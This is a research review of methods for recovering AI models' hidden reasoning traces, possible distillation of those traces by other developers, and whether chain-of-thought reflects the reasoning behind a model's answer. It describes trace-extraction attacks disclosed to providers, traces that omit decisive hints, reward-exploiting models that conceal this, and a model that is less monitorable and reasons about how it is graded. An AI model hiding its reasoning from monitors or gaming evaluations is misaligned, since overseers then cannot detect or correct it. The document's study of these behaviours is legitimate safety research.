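Panfilov and colleagues did not train a student model on the recovered traces. As evidence that such traces are valuable, they cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that used GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher. The student scored 68.4% on MATH500 after training on answers and 76.0% after training on reconstructed traces. The reconstructed traces were invented, so the experiment does not show how much genuine ones would add.

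The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported the underlying weakness in May 2026, but the paper quotes him as saying that the providers did not acknowledge "any security implications". Every provider acknowledged the later report from Panfilov and colleagues, who could not repeat their attacks afterwards. The researchers say the companies have largely fixed the flaw by checking stored reasoning more strictly, for example by accepting it only in the conversation and for the model that produced it.

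Outside researchers can no longer repeat the experiment because of the fix, but the companies could still check the results if they kept the original traces. The fix does not solve the more basic problem that a model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to use it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore consider encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden", and *EchoCoT* tries to recover it from the model that wrote it.

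### *EchoCoT* on Gemini and Claude

The CISPA researchers tested a strengthened version of their method on 400 questions, 100 from each of the four collections they had used for open-weight models. All three Gemini models were from Google's smaller, cheaper Flash line. The two right-hand columns include only traces that had a summary and were within 30% of the reported length.

| Model | Length within 10% | Length off by 10–30% | Traces checked against a summary | Summary claims supported | Summary token recall |
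|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 22.0% | 205 | 95.4% | 0.605 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.0% | 29.8% | 247 | 92.9% | 0.435 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 10.8% | 119 | 85.0% | 0.479 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 68.5% | 312 | 98.7% | 0.828 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0% | 65.8% | 95 | 99.4% | 0.836 |

The method worked best on Gemini 2.5 Flash and worst on Sonnet 4.6 when judged by the share of lengths within 10%. Judged by the summaries, however, it worked best on the Claude models.

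The low share of close matches for Claude may be due to how the researchers counted tokens. Anthropic's tokenizer was unavailable, so they used a public one. Overall, they counted 1,403 recovered tokens against 1,747 reported for Sonnet, and 1,017 against 1,280 for Opus, about a fifth too few in both cases. The recovery method may have missed about a fifth of the text, or the public tokenizer may split the same text into fewer tokens. Counting the recovered text with Claude's own API, as Panfilov and colleagues did, would show which explanation is right.

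The summary scores depend on how each provider writes its summaries. In *EchoCoT*'s example from Sonnet 4.6, about the first ten lines of Anthropic's summary also appear word for word in the recovered text, probably because both contain lines from the hidden trace. That makes this passage better evidence of copying than any of the averages. But if Anthropic's summaries often keep the original wording, this will also raise Claude's recall. In the Gemini 3.5 Flash example, Google's summary is a new essay about the model's approach, so even a perfect copy of the trace would share less of its wording. The recovered text still scored 0.864, well above the model's average of 0.479, probably because a text of 17,645 tokens contains most of the ordinary words that any summary of the problem would use.

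The researchers tuned the method on the same signals they later used to judge it, though on different questions from the test. For four of the models, those signals were length and summary recall. For each test question, they then kept the attempt closest to the reported length. Choosing from at most three attempts helps much less than choosing from 50, but it still makes the length results look better. Opus 4.6 rarely returned a summary, so they tuned the method for that model on length alone, and it still had the highest recall. Claude's high summary scores therefore probably don't come from tuning on summaries.

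The researchers didn't use the share of supported claims for tuning, but the paper gives no score for a second attempt at the same problem, so there is no baseline to compare it with. The figures of 85% to 99% also exclude many failures. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, 67.5% of the recovered texts had a length error above 30%, so the researchers didn't check them against a summary.

*EchoCoT*'s fitted line for turning summary recall into an estimated token F1 comes from 332 traces of open-weight models:

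$$F_1 \approx 0.88\,R_{\text{sum}}+0.15.$$

The fit is loose, as summary recall accounts for only a third of the variation in token F1. Applied to the averages in the table, the line gives a token F1 of about 0.88 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.89 for Opus 4.6, and 0.68, 0.53 and 0.57 for the Gemini models. The estimates for the two newer Gemini models are below the same-model baseline of about 0.6, so they would be unremarkable even if accurate. They may be too low because Google's summaries reword the trace, but in that case the line is unsuitable for Gemini.

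The best evidence for Gemini comes from individual long traces. In a separate run with a higher reasoning setting, the method recovered 33,463 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.6% more than the reported 32,948. A match this close is unlikely by chance, but the researchers chose it as their longest example. On open-weight models, most texts of about the right length were near-verbatim copies, so it is reasonable to guess that this one is too. However, the researchers had to change the method for commercial models, so the earlier rates may not apply.

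*EchoCoT* reports no success rates for OpenAI's models and mentions failed attempts on them. The researchers told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings.

### Do other developers' models resemble the recovered traces?

After recovering the traces, Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs that other developers had trained on similar text. They mainly suspected two open-weight models, Kimi-K3 from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.2 from Z.AI, but state that their analysis cannot establish distillation.

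In the main experiment, the researchers started Kimi-K3's reasoning with the first 1% of a recovered Opus 4.8 trace, often only about five tokens, and let the model write the rest of its reasoning and the answer. If Kimi-K3 had learned from Claude's outputs, a few typical opening words might bring out more of Claude's patterns. They compared the start of the visible answer with Opus's answer to the same question, using 30 very difficult expert questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. They ran the same test on Inkling, another open-weight model. The scores below measure overlap in sequences of one to three words, using the most similar answer from each batch.

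| Model | Source of the opening words and comparison answer | Science and mathematics: without → with opening words | Other subjects: without → with opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi-K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |

When Kimi-K3 was given the opening words of a Claude trace, its answers moved towards Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions. Inkling's answers hardly changed, and neither did Kimi-K3's when the opening words came from Inkling. This is good evidence that Kimi-K3 responds unusually strongly to the start of a Claude trace. Without those words, however, Inkling's answers were closer to Opus's than Kimi-K3's were.

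The effect on the reasoning itself is smaller and less specific. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell two sets of traces apart by their spelling and phrasing, where a score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. When Kimi-K3 started with four words from Opus, the score for Kimi-K3 and Opus fell from 0.99 to 0.97. For GLM-5.2 and Opus, it fell from 0.99 to 0.94, so the traces were still very easy to tell apart in both cases. Starting Kimi-K3 with four words from Kimi-K2.5, an older Moonshot model, lowered its score against Opus to 0.96, so the shift did not require Opus's words.

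Kimi-K3's reasoning also resembles GPT-5.6 Sol's when it is given no opening words. The two models share 12 of the 40 phrases most characteristic of each one's reasoning, including hedges such as "perhaps" and "likely". In the paper's examples, a recovered GPT-5 trace begins "We need need", as do several of Kimi-K3's ordinary traces. A few examples prove little, but two developers would be unlikely to arrive at this phrase separately.

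Training on hidden traces would explain these similarities, and the companies' reports of copying campaigns make that possibility harder to dismiss. But both styles were also openly available, in the reasoning that Claude 3.7 Sonnet displayed and in the raw traces of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Developers could also have trained on visible answers, or on public text containing those answers. Similar training methods might produce some of the same habits without any copying.

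Another of the paper's tests suggests that Claude's visible answers are a more likely source than its hidden traces. The researchers estimated how many attempts each model would need to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's text exactly. Kimi-K3 would need about 10 billion for the reasoning, so they found no sign that it had memorised the traces. For the visible answer, with the full Opus trace as context, Kimi-K3 would need about 100,000 attempts, compared with about 10 million for GLM-5.2 and more than 100 trillion for Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 are therefore unusually good at predicting how Opus presents an answer, which they could have learned from text that Anthropic shows to every customer.

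The tests are also uncalibrated. Researchers could train one copy of a model on Claude's answers and another on Claude-style reasoning traces, then run both through the same tests. If only the second copy behaved like Kimi-K3, the evidence that Kimi-K3 was trained on reasoning traces would be much stronger, though it wouldn't show where the traces came from.

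## Reasoning written in another channel when hidden reasoning is off

*Capable yet Parsimonious*, a September 2026 paper from Aalborg University in Denmark, studies new reasoning that models write in the open, whereas Panfilov and colleagues and *EchoCoT* tried to recover reasoning that commercial models had already written. The Aalborg researchers switched off each model's hidden reasoning, or turned it down as far as possible, and led the model to reason in a field the user can read. In most cases, this left no hidden trace to recover.

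On mathematics and programming problems, the visible reasoning raises accuracy nearly as much as native reasoning does. It is also a reasonable basis for comparing how different models work. The paper's most interesting result for copying is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produces traces so terse that weaker models sometimes get the answer wrong even when the trace contains it.

### Accuracy on open-weight models

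The researchers first tested two open-weight models on the 80 competition mathematics problems they had used for the same-model baseline. The table shows the percentage solved, averaged over ten rounds.

| Model | Hidden reasoning off | Visible reasoning | Native reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.5 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 84.3 | 89.9 |

Visible reasoning gave DeepSeek the whole benefit of native reasoning and gave GLM about 92% of it. With hidden reasoning off, accuracy more than doubled when the model wrote out its reasoning. This is good evidence that the visible text helps the model solve the problem and isn't just an explanation made up afterwards.

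The accuracy in the left column still reflects some reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote reasoning steps in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions when its thinking mode was off. When they told five models to give only the answer, mean accuracy on such questions fell by about 15 percentage points. The table therefore compares the short working in an ordinary answer with the much longer working in the visible field.

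In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary answers with hidden reasoning off averaged 442 tokens and solved 25.0% of the mathematics problems. Asking it to show every step raised this to 906 tokens and 36.3%, but Sol mostly wrote tidy solutions without the false starts of a real trace. When Sol reasoned in the visible field instead, it averaged 1,940 tokens and solved 81.3% in one version of the test, and 3,481 tokens and 91.3% in another. Native reasoning of similar length did about equally well on these problems (78.8% with 1,599 tokens and 92.5% with 3,403).

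### Similarity to native traces

The researchers then compared the visible reasoning with native traces by the same model for the same problems.

| Model | Texts compared | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Five-word Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Two native traces | 0.613 | 0.198 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Visible and native | 0.538 | 0.188 | 0.017 |
| GLM-5.2 | Two native traces | 0.588 | 0.196 | 0.019 |
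| GLM-5.2 | Visible and native | 0.465 | 0.171 | 0.008 |

DeepSeek's visible reasoning is almost as similar to a native trace as a second native trace is. Its ROUGE-1 score is somewhat lower, but length may explain part of the difference. For both models, the visible text was typically about 40% longer than the native trace, and a text of that length can score at most 0.83 even if it contains every word of the original.

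GLM's visible reasoning is less similar to its native traces, and shares less than half as many five-word sequences with them as two native traces share with each other. In another of the paper's experiments, traces by models from different developers had five-word scores of 0.004 to 0.010 on a subset of the same problems. By this measure, GLM's visible reasoning is no more similar to its native traces than traces by different developers' models are to each other. ROUGE-L hardly distinguishes between models, as one pair of models from different developers scored 0.197, about the same as two native traces by DeepSeek.

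Visible and native reasoning had a broadly similar mix of step types in roughly the same order, with reading at the start and more checking towards the end. But on expert questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, DeepSeek's visible reasoning contained relatively more analysis, planning and calculation than its native traces, and less exploration and fewer comments on its own progress, such as noticing a mistake or deciding to change approach. The visible text may therefore underrepresent some of the rough work that distinguishes a trace from a polished solution.

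### Whether the visible text is a fair stand-in

The researchers cite similar accuracy, wording and structure as evidence that visible reasoning is a fair stand-in for native reasoning. Accuracy is the strongest evidence of the three, because the measures of wording (ROUGE-L) and structure (the mix of step types) hardly distinguish one model's reasoning from another's.

How closely the visible reasoning must match the hidden reasoning depends on the purpose. To find out whether Astra generally writes less than Sol, a researcher needs visible reasoning that preserves the differences between models, and small changes in style don't matter much. Explaining a particular answer would still require the original trace.

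For closed models, the paper could not determine whether the text reflects a model's actual reasoning or "merely provides a useful behavioral proxy". It adds that the text may be a by-product of making the model write in an unusual place.

### Results on closed models

The closed models were Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. The researchers used the 80 mathematics problems, 100 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and 100 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each cell gives the percentage solved with hidden reasoning off, then with visible reasoning, then with native reasoning.

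| Model | Mathematics | *Humanity's Last Exam* | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5 / 85.0 / 86.3 | 24 / 27 / 33 | 58 / 82 / 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.5 / 81.3 / 77.5 | 17 / 22 / 21 | 52 / 77 / 77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 / 91.3 / 97.5 | 13 / 23 / 25 | 47 / 90 / 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – / 93.8 / 97.5 | – / 32 / 35 | – / 89 / 92 |

Visible reasoning comes close to native reasoning in nearly every case. The clearest exception is Opus 4.8 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where visible reasoning provided only a third of the gain from native reasoning, though the shortfall was six questions out of 100.

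Astra has no result with hidden reasoning off because OpenAI lets users lower hidden reasoning but not disable it. In the version of the mathematics test that the researchers chose, OpenAI's usage counts showed no hidden reasoning on 75 of the 80 problems. In two other versions, Astra averaged 887 and 1,386 tokens of hidden reasoning per problem. When the researchers turned hidden reasoning up on 47 of the problems, Astra solved them all, but at most 18 of its responses contained no hidden reasoning. Some of the hidden reasoning included further checks or derivations, so the visible text was not always the complete working.

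The missing baseline also makes it hard to tell how much Astra's visible text contributed to its score. Astra is unusually good at mathematics without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated its time horizon without such reasoning, meaning the time a person would need for problems the model solves half the time, at 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 for Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

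The method failed completely on three newer Claude models (Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). Opus 5 still wrote out its reasoning when asked directly about the same kind of harmless mathematics problem, so the restriction did not cover every visible explanation.

### How the models' traces differ

The researchers compared the models' traces by length and by how often each model returned to an earlier step. To build a tree from each trace, DeepSeek-V4-Flash outlined the trace as a series of steps and assigned each passage to the step it worked on. Depth is the last step the trace reaches. Width is the largest number of passages, or nodes, at any one step, so it grows when a model tries alternatives or redoes its work. The table gives mean lengths and median tree sizes for the mathematics problems.

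| Model | Native reasoning (tokens) | Visible output (tokens) | Width | Depth | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,903 | 1,752 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5,526 | 3,925 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24,087 | 16,283 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27,846 | 27,851 | 28.5 | 13.0 | 136.0 |

Astra's traces are much shorter and have far fewer branches, but go through about as many steps. Astra wrote about two and a half passages per step, while Sonnet 5 wrote about ten. For all four models, though, the median width is about a fifth of the median number of nodes, so Astra branches about as much as the others relative to the size of its tree.

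Astra also leaves out routine working. When checking that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161, it wrote little more than the quotient and "yes". Sol multiplied 101 by 4,161, and Opus did the same multiplication in two parts. Passages were about as long in Astra's traces as in Sol's and Opus's, so Astra's traces are shorter mostly because they contain fewer passages.

The visible lengths aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used the version of the test that drew the longest reasoning from Sol. In the other version, Sol's reasoning was only slightly longer than Astra's, and its accuracy was also lower. The native token counts don't depend on that choice, and they rank the four models in the same order.

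This comparison agrees with findings from OpenAI, which can read Astra's raw traces. OpenAI reports that Astra tends to produce shorter, less informative chains of thought than Sol and seems less likely to put its reasoning into words. The UK AI Security Institute also found Astra's raw reasoning more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. This agreement is better evidence than any of the overlap scores that visible reasoning can be used to compare models.

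### What other models can do with the traces

To test whether terse traces are still useful, the researchers gave one model's visible reasoning, without the separate final answer, to a second model. The second model then had to answer the same problem in a single response with its own hidden reasoning off. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar test, on the premise that skipped steps leave a weaker model less to build on.

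All the readers could use traces from Sol and Opus with little loss of accuracy. With Astra's traces, strong readers did nearly as well as Astra, but weaker ones did not. Of the 80 problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small Anthropic model) got 18 wrong, GPT-5.4 nano (a small OpenAI model) got 16 wrong, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 15 wrong. The weaker readers still did much better than they had without a trace.

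The correct answer appeared explicitly in Astra's traces for 73 of the 80 problems. Haiku still got 15 of those 73 wrong, and the other two models each got 11 wrong. In one example, each of four exam questions is equally likely to be on algebra, combinatorics, geometry or number theory. The task is to find the probability that number theory appears, given that the other three topics all do. Astra's trace has 24 arrangements with all four topics and 36 without number theory, giving 24/60, or 2/5. Haiku answered correctly, but DeepSeek answered 4/7 and GPT-5.4 nano answered 2/3, the result of dividing 24 by 36.

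Weaker models can usually use a trace well if it spells out its steps. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave traces by three open-weight models to four weaker ones, including one that solved only 16% of AIME problems on its own. With complete traces, the weaker models' accuracy on AIME was on average within 0.2 percentage points of that of the models that wrote them. This makes Astra's terse style a plausible reason for the losses, but AIME answers are whole numbers and may be easier to pick out of a trace. The traces in the Aalborg test also differed in length, content and correctness, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of terseness.

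High accuracy in such a test may only show that the reader found the answer in the text. Cheng and colleagues gave readers part of an AIME trace. When the readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came once the trace had stated the result. When they could continue reasoning, 88% came before the trace stated it, so the partial traces did help them work towards a solution.

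### Why reading is different from training

A model reading a trace for the exact question it must answer can ignore everything except the result. A student model trained on traces must later write its own reasoning for new questions, so it also has to learn the steps. If Astra writes a quotient without showing the division, the student has to learn to produce that quotient without any working. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) notes that missing steps or unfamiliar wording can make a trace a poor training target even when its final answer is correct.

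Terse traces could therefore be even less useful for training a weak student than the reading test suggests. They could also be more useful, because a student sees thousands of examples and may get used to shorthand that is new to a reader. The available training results point towards their being less useful. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a student trained with the terser of two equally accurate teachers reached 56.88% accuracy, compared with 58.96% with the other teacher. *Compress-Distill* (2026) got worse results from compressed traces than from full ones at every student size it tested. Neither experiment used Astra's traces.

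The Aalborg researchers did not train any student models. They predict that writing out the missing steps in a terse trace would restore most of its usefulness to weak readers and make little difference to strong ones. Training one student on Astra's original traces and another on expanded versions would show whether this also holds for distillation.

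## Whether the hidden trace is itself the model's reasoning

Even a perfect copy of a hidden trace contains only what the model wrote, and a model computes a great deal that it never writes down. Experiments on open-weight models suggest that the written steps help the model reach its answer on hard problems. But the model often settles on an answer before the trace states it, and the trace often omits something that influenced the answer.

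### Three claims about a trace

To produce each token, a language model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations, then uses these to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Only the chosen token goes into the trace. The activations depend only on the text and the model's parameters, so anyone with an open-weight model and the exact text can run the text through the model again and inspect the computation. Outsiders can't do this with an exact trace from Claude or GPT, because they don't have the parameters.

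Calling a trace the model's reasoning can mean that the model wrote it before the answer, that it influenced the answer, or that it includes everything that influenced the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. When a note is added saying that a professor favours C, the model writes a trace justifying C on chemical grounds and then answers C. The trace came before the answer, but to find out whether it influenced the answer, a researcher would have to alter or shorten it and see whether the answer changes. Either way, the trace is incomplete because it leaves out the professor's opinion. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this kind of omission a "completeness violation".

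Researchers usually discuss these questions under the term "faithfulness", which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as how closely the written steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer. The paper found unfaithful traces on standard test questions, without planted hints. Recovering a trace almost verbatim doesn't show whether it is faithful, because an unfaithful trace could be recovered just as accurately.

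### When the model settles on its answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether traces keep pace with the model's internal progress. They ran nine open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems and split each trace into steps. After each step they applied the logit lens, which converts the model's internal activations into token probabilities, as if it had to choose its next token immediately. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet.

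Let $c_i$ be 1 if the model is committed after step $i$ and 0 if not, and let $w_i$ be 1 if the text has stated the answer by then. For a trace of $T$ steps, the agreement is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[c_i=w_i],$$

the share of steps on which the two match. If the model commits at step 3 of ten and the text states the answer at step 8, they disagree on steps 3 to 7 and the agreement is 50%.

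The average agreement was 61.9%, but it ranged from 4.4% to 91.6% and depended more on the problems than on the model. Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five overlapping types. In the largest type, which covers 58.0% of the mismatches, the probability of the answer barely changes during the step. They call these "confabulated steps" and interpret them as deliberation written after the model has settled on its answer.

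They also tested this interpretation by changing the text. Replacing one of these steps with text from another problem lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while replacing a random other step lowered it by 2.1 points. The difference supports their interpretation but is small, because losing any one step of a long trace usually doesn't change the answer. On PrOntoQA, a set of symbolic logic problems, however, replacing a supposedly empty step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

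When the researchers cut traces short, the results also depended on the task. On logic puzzles and general-knowledge questions, stopping at a confabulated step gave better answers than stopping at a nearby step. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the choice of step made no difference. So there is no evidence that confabulated steps matter less than their neighbours on the harder calculations.

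Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, got a similar overall result without using activations. They cut traces by gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B after each sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence. They kept only traces where the reasoning had clearly changed that confidence. A single sentence usually produced most of the rise in confidence, often well before the end of the trace. That sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for Gemma, and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss.

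Scalena and colleagues then altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss's traces for AIME 2025 problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the decisive sentence, and in 61% when they came before it. The comparison isn't quite even, because in the second case they also removed the rest of the trace, where the model might have caught the error.

Altering half of the numbers in the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so their conclusion that this text has little or no influence on the answer goes too far. The model may also be using a check that finds no mistake, even though such a check leaves the answer unchanged.

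### Limits of reading commitment from activations

The logit lens measures commitment indirectly, and Li and colleagues' version tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. Their threshold of 0.3 is also low for a settled answer, although the average agreement hardly changed when they tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

The measure can also lag behind the reasoning. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-14B uses a standard inequality to show that an expression is at least 16, and the measured probability of the answer is 0. In the next step the model writes that the minimum is therefore 16, and the probability jumps to 1. The logit lens seems to have detected that the model was about to state the answer, not that it had worked it out. Li and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

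A result on ProsQA, a set of problems about finding a path through a network, raises the same doubt. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 appeared to have settled on the right answer after a single step, then wrote more than 30 further steps. Yet the models solved almost none of these problems when they had to answer directly, and over 94% when they could reason first. Either the first step supplies nearly all the reasoning the models need, or the logit lens detects something weaker than a settled answer.

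The 58% figure needs particular caution. A step counts as confabulated if the text and the measurement disagree and the measured probability hardly moves. That could include steps where the text has already stated the answer but the logit lens has failed to detect it. Li and colleagues checked 1,704 such steps and found the model committed throughout, but that is less than 2% of the total. They also estimate that about 85% of confabulated steps come from traces in which the model did not commit to an answer two or more steps before the text stated it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that confabulated steps are mostly written after the model has settled on an answer, though some of those traces may never state the answer in the expected form.

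Other readouts give the measure some support. A trained version of the logit lens agreed with it on at least 99% of steps. Patchscopes, a different technique, agreed on about 75%, and in nearly all the disagreements it found the correct answer when the logit lens did not. Li and colleagues also removed the component of the activations that points towards the answer, which changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases. But the 55% figure comes from 20 problems, and some outputs broke down into repeated fragments, so part of the effect may come from general damage to the model.

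The study is therefore good evidence that, in small and medium-sized models, the text often does not match the model's internal progress. It provides only weak evidence about how much of a trace merely looks like reasoning, and little direct evidence about the much larger commercial models whose traces people want to recover.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Hint experiments test whether a trace includes what influenced the answer. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that they found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit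 hints for reward, its traces acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the overall rate was 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit and his criteria for acknowledgement were broader, so the increase probably doesn't mean that traces have become more faithful. He may also have tested a different version of R1.

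The rates also depend heavily on the scoring method. Young's second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and it raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Differences between kinds of hint are more informative than the absolute rates. Hints from an illicitly obtained answer key were acknowledged in the traces 79.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a professor's opinion and only 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

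Some apparent omissions may be coincidences, since a model can switch to the hinted option for unrelated reasons. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by asking open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by using hints that point to a wrong answer.

In a follow-up from August 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested newer models and subtler influences. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. Sometimes the models had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. A trace passed only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer; mentioning the preference was not enough.

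All 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, recorded this decision less often when the information came through a tool rather than a user message, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The absolute rates are less certain because some answers may have matched the preference by chance, with no decision to record. Each question had two opposing sides, and answers followed the preference only 43% to 58% of the time.

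Since 2025, tests have become broader and in some cases stricter, and they show large differences between models. Neither follow-up tested a closed commercial model, so they don't show how complete the current traces of Claude or GPT are.

Young's results also show why a genuine trace can be worth reading even if it is incomplete. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. A trace can mention the hint without admitting that it influenced the answer, but the hidden text clearly contains information that the answer leaves out and that a reconstructed trace could not reliably supply.

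### Why hard problems still need the written steps

The strongest reason to think that traces contain real reasoning is that models do much worse without them. In Li and colleagues' own tests, average accuracy rose from 27.0% with direct answers to 68.6% with written reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between a model's internal progress and its written reasoning depends on task difficulty. They studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At each point in a trace, they used a trained classifier to predict the final answer from the activations, and another model to judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

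On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the classifier could often predict the answer near the start, long before the reader could find it in the text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, the classifier and the reader improved at similar rates. For R1, the average difference between their rates, where 0 means they improved at the same rate, was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss, the difference fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so even on the harder questions its text matched its internal progress less closely than R1's did.

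Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the predicted answer shifted a lot. A phrase like "Wait, no" in a trace is therefore often a sign of real uncertainty, though the evidence was mixed on whether the words and the shift came at the same moment.

The comparison of easy and hard questions favours the view that models reason in the text when they need to. Li and colleagues found an apparently contrary result, that written reasoning helped most where text and commitment agreed least (a correlation of −0.42). This is weaker evidence because it depends on ProsQA, without which the correlation is +0.09, indistinguishable from zero.

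However, written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it. A model may need thousands of tokens to solve a problem and still not mention a hint that decided which solution it preferred. What counts as a hard problem also changes as models improve. Boppana and colleagues found that the largest R1 model's answers were predictable earlier than those of its small distilled versions. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can solve some problems that would take a person half an hour.

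### What OpenAI reports about Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well overseers can detect misbehaviour, partly by reading the trace. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its trace. OpenAI told Axios (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026) that it had not intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning than earlier models.

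OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk of monitoring missing something may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the evidence that hard problems require written steps. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's wider alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

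Counting what appears in a trace is less informative if the model writes less of its reasoning down. On 9 September, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to stress that its measure of "metagaming" (reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored) covers only what the model writes in its chain of thought. If a later model scored lower, it might be metagaming less or writing less of it down. For the same reason, a perfect copy of an Astra trace may reveal less about how the model reached its answer than a perfect copy of a Sol trace.

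### What "similar to the true reasoning" can mean

A recovered text can resemble the model's reasoning at several levels, and each needs its own test.

| Level | What has to match | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The tokens of the hidden trace | Exact matching spans and length |
| Method | The steps and intermediate results | Pairing up equivalent steps |
| Influence | Which steps the answer depends on | Cutting or altering both texts and comparing the answers |
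| Computation | The activations behind the text | Running the exact text through the model's own parameters |

Two texts can contain similar answers even when their wording differs. Scalena and colleagues compared the provisional answers that gpt-oss-20b reached before its final one in separate traces for the same MATH-500 problems, and found a median Jaccard overlap of 0.71. The five-word sequences in two native traces by DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.02. A recovered text could therefore be a poor copy of a trace and still show most of the answers that the model considered.

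The recovery studies compared wording, steps and final answers, but did not test whether the same steps influenced the answer in both texts. Researchers could test this on an open-weight model by cutting off the original and recovered traces at matching steps and making the model answer from each. If the answers changed at the same steps, the recovered text would be a good guide to which steps mattered in the original, even if the wording differed.

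Comparing a recovered trace with the original can't show whether either is a complete record of the model's reasoning, because even a perfect copy omits whatever the original omitted. A researcher could plant a hint in a question to a commercial model and look for it in the recovered trace. Finding the hint would be informative, but if it was missing, the researcher could not tell whether the model had left it out of the original trace or only out of the copy.

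## What a student learns from traces, summaries and answers

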